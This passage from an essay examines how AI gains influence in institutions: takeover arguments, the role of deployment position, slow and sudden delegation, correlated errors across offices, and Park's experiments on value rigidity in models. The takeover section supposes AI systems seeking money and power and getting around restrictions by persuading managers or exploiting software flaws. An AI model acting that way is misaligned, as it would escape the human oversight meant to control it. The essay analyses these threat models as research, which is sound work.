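Resistance has succeeded in some small cases. Scholars and writers won their lawsuit over the humanities grants, and Kentucky judges gradually returned to their old bail practices. But the courts and judges in these cases still had the authority and skills that Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose. Jedlička's alternative is not very reassuring either, since he thinks conflict over the expected arrival of advanced AI could be among the most serious disruptions.

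### Systems that obtain better positions

Work on AI takeover treats position as a much weaker limit, on the view that sufficiently capable systems will be given better positions by institutions or will obtain them themselves. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales describes how AI progress could speed itself up, since AI can help researchers build better AI and profits from AI can pay for more research. He also expects AI systems to become more numerous.

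The argument then assumes that many of these systems will pursue goals. Money and other forms of power help with almost any goal, so the systems may try to acquire them. They may succeed if there are many such systems and people have already put them in charge of important processes.

AI can gain influence across society without a sudden leap in capability. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) puts less weight than some other accounts on very rapid progress or on a single actor dominating the world. *Why the superintelligent AI agents we are racing to create would absorb power, not grant it* argues that increasingly autonomous AI will itself absorb more and more power, whereas a tool gives power to its user. *The Digital Gorilla* similarly contrasts AI with the printing press and electricity, which mainly amplified the power of existing people and organisations.

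An AI system may be given a better position or seize one, and each depends on different conditions. A bank may give a model a larger role because it is cheap and accurate, even if the model has no goals. To seize a position, a system must try to get around its restrictions and be able to do so. Someone can therefore accept that capable systems will gain influence and still doubt that they will take over.

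A strong objection to the idea of seizure is that people control the passwords, budgets and legal permissions a system would need, so wanting access is not enough to get it. Narayanan and Kapoor go further, saying that controlling AI does not seem particularly hard, even without first giving it the right values.

Defenders of the takeover argument can reply that a capable system might persuade the people who enforce these restrictions or exploit flaws in the software that enforces them. Position limits a system independently of its capability only if the system cannot influence that enforcement. A database protected by well-tested software may meet this condition, but a system might get a busy manager to waive a rule.

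The disagreement is narrower than it first appears. *Why the superintelligent AI agents we are racing to create would absorb power, not grant it* accepts that developers might be able to control superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, if they expanded its capability gradually and proved mathematically that the system has certain properties (formal verification). It adds that this would require them to reverse almost all their current priorities and practices. So even with superintelligence, much depends on whether people will accept the drawbacks of keeping the limits.

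### How capability acts through position

A more capable model can change decisions in several ways. Most simply, it produces better output, and the official who reads that output decides differently. Managers who see that the model performs well may also change its position by displaying its output automatically or no longer reviewing it. Or they may give it access to more records, which in turn changes its output.

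Influence can also lead to greater capability, because a widely used system brings in money, and perhaps records of its use, that can help its developer build a better one. Laws, budgets and staff shortages affect a system's position too, whatever its capability.

A study that replaces the model while holding position and data access fixed measures only the model's direct effect on influence, which statisticians call a controlled direct effect. Studies that vary position do not show why an institution would choose one position over another. To estimate how much a better model would change across society, researchers also need to know how institutions would respond to it.

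The invented office with a weak and a strong model shows how much a study can miss. The weak model changed 2% of decisions on request and 8% when its output appeared automatically, while the strong model changed 3% and 14%. Suppose there are many such offices, and that 20% of them would make the weak model automatic but 60% would do so with the strong one. The average influence is then:

- Weak model: 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 8% = 3.2%
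- Strong model: 0.4 × 3% + 0.6 × 14% = 9.6%

The better model raises influence by 6.4 points. If every office had kept the position it chose for the weak model, the increase would have been 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 6 = 2 points. The other 4.4 points come from offices giving the better model a better position, and a study that held position fixed would miss them.

Researchers could test whether position limits AI's influence by measuring how often institutions move better models into more influential positions. If institutions rarely do this, position is a real limit, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect. If competition forces nearly all of them to do it, position only delays the effect of capability.

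In some of the cases, a system's position did not closely follow its capability. Dane County began showing its risk assessment to judges in all eligible cases in 2020, years before Ben-Michael and colleagues found that it had not made decisions more accurate. The grant and contract reviews are further examples. These few cases cannot establish what institutions usually do, but they are a reason not to treat position as a safeguard, since an institution that ignores capability may give a poor model a powerful position.

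Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, suggests another reason for delegating. Managers who disagree about a choice, such as whether to favour safety or speed, may hand it to a model because its fixed preferences settle the argument. The model would then gain influence because it is inflexible rather than capable. Park has not tested this idea, but it is plausible. If it is right, models would get the most influence over the decisions people find hardest to agree on.

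### Whether delegation keeps up with capability

Almost a year after OpenAI released "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used them on any given day. Narayanan and Kapoor cite this largely unused capability as evidence that AI spreads slowly.

Later events support them less. With GPT-5, ChatGPT began to choose automatically when to use a thinking model, and use of thinking models rose sharply. People had been slow to select the better model themselves, but one company removed that obstacle by changing the default. When one vendor controls the deployment position of a system that hundreds of millions of people use, adoption can be slow for a year and then very fast.

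Doctors were also slow to ask AI for advice on diagnosis. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which about 11% of doctors used a chatbot for a second opinion in 2023 and 12% in 2024. Most used AI for something, but this included transcribing dictated notes. Models have improved greatly since then, so these figures are a poor guide to current use, but they show that delegation can stay almost flat for a year while capability rises.

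Public institutions can be slower still. *Beyond Model Readiness* describes a school system where a team developed an early model for estimating children's body measurements from photographs within two months. Collecting data from more schools took over six months longer because the team had to negotiate approval and access at each site. Internal reviewers of a second tool, which analysed children's reading aloud, required safeguards against stigmatising labels and limits on who could see the risk scores before the tool could be used more widely.

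A more capable model would not have removed most of these obstacles. But a state school system does not risk losing pupils to a competitor that skips the approvals. The competitive pressure that Kulveit and colleagues describe should be much stronger in business, so evidence from public bodies probably understates how readily companies delegate to AI.

Das and colleagues found that about 86% of the 409 systems in Canada's register of government AI systems were designed for departments' own employees. About 44% of the systems were in development and 39% were in production. The entries generally describe trained staff making the decisions, which suggests that departments mostly delegate parts of a task, such as searching or summarising, rather than the whole decision.

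However, the register counts systems, not the decisions they affect. A trade website's chatbot that draws on 50 frequently asked questions counts as one system, and so does a border tool that ranks matches and flags travellers. Das and colleagues also note that Chinook, a tool used to process visa and permit applications, does not appear in the register under that name.

None of this evidence measures both delegation and capability over several years. An institution could measure both by recording the share of decisions that take effect without a person opening the file, and by testing each new model on the same set of the institution's past cases. If the share rose soon after the test scores did, and rose less in departments that kept the old model, this would be good evidence that greater capability was increasing AI's influence by leading the institution to delegate more decisions to it.

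### When many offices use the same model

A small influence on each institution can add up to a large one. A model that changes 3% of 10 million decisions changes 300,000 of them. The effect on society also depends on whether the changes point in the same direction.

Suppose 100 offices each decide 100,000 applications. In each office, a model changes 3,000 decisions, 2,000 in one direction and 1,000 in the other. The office therefore ends up with either 1,000 more approvals or 1,000 more refusals than it would have had without the model. If the two outcomes are equally likely, the typical size of the combined shift, measured as a standard deviation, is

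1,000 × √[n + n(n − 1)ρ],

where n is the number of offices and ρ is the correlation between the shifts in any two of them. If the offices use unrelated models, ρ is 0 and the typical shift is 10,000 decisions, because most of the individual shifts cancel out. If they all use one model that leans the same way everywhere, ρ is 1 and the shift is 100,000. Even a correlation of 0.2 gives about 46,000. The number of changed decisions is 300,000 in every case.

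Shared errors also make it harder for a person to get a second chance. If five employers use unrelated models that each wrongly reject 10% of good applicants, the chance that all five reject a given good applicant is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. If they use the same model in the same way, the chance could be close to 1 in 10.

Offices that use the same product may still make different errors, since each writes its own instructions and connects its own records. Canada's register shows some of the conditions for shared errors, but it doesn't show whether they occur. External vendors developed about 38% of the systems, including 46 from Microsoft. Several departments have also adopted or adapted CANChat, a chatbot from the broadcasting and telecommunications regulator. A shared chatbot may give staff in different departments the same misleading summary, but their decisions will be wrong in the same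 way only if they rely on it for similar cases.

Park's experiments suggest that even models from different vendors can tend toward the same choices. He wrote 20 business dilemmas, each with two defensible options, one of which fitted the values that vendors train into their models, such as safety and honesty. In one dilemma, a food company finds contamination that is below the legal limit but rising, and must either keep producing while it monitors the problem or stop to find the source. Each model answered every dilemma 50 times with neutral wording, and 50 times each under pressure from shareholders, a financial crisis and competitors.

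With neutral wording, small models from OpenAI and Anthropic chose the option that fitted the vendors' values every time in all 20 dilemmas. Under pressure, the OpenAI model switched to the other option in most of its answers in 15 of 60 tests, while the Anthropic model did so in only one. A company that bought both models for independent advice would therefore have received the same recommendation from each in every neutral test. Stopping production may well be the right choice, so this agreement is not evidence of error. But if the recommendation is wrong for a particular company, the second model is unlikely to reveal it.

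Park compares two versions of Meta's Llama model to test whether training causes this rigidity. He counts a reversal when a model that favoured the vendors' values under neutral wording chooses the other option in most of its answers under pressure. The version without the final stages of training reversed in 20 of 30 tests, and the fully trained version in 5 of 57.

Park describes how hard a reversal is by calculating how far a model's probabilities must move to reach even odds. For a model that chooses an option with probability p, the distance is ½ ln[1 / (4p(1 − p))], which is 0.51 when p is 90% and 1.61 when p is 99%. The formula gives the distance the model would have to move, but Park cannot observe how far the model's training allows it to move.

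The comparison probably overstates the effect of training in values. In the dilemmas where the less trained Llama favoured the vendors' values, it did so only 58% of the time on average, so a small change was enough to reverse that preference. The final training also teaches a model to follow instructions and answer questions properly, which could make its answers more consistent regardless of the values it learned.

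Park found a clearer shift in whose interests the models favoured. He asked both versions of Llama to rank shareholders, employees, customers, communities and sustainability in eight business decisions. The less trained version put shareholders first in 69% of its answers and customers first in 8%. After the final training, these figures were 28% and 42%. The rankings stayed about as unequal, so training changed which group the model favoured without making it more balanced. If many companies used the trained version, the advice they received would all lean towards customers, although none had chosen this.

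Park concludes that better prompts cannot solve the problem, because the vendor decides how far a model's recommendations can move. His tests do not establish this. He added short descriptions of outside pressure, but did not give the model a company's written policy to apply. The experiments also stop at the recommendation, so they do not show how often a manager would follow it.

Vendors can still change the advice in many offices at once by updating a model. Park recommends that organisations repeat such tests after every update. Offices that use the same vendor could each run the tests on a common set of past cases, using their own instructions and records, and count how often their systems make the same mistake.
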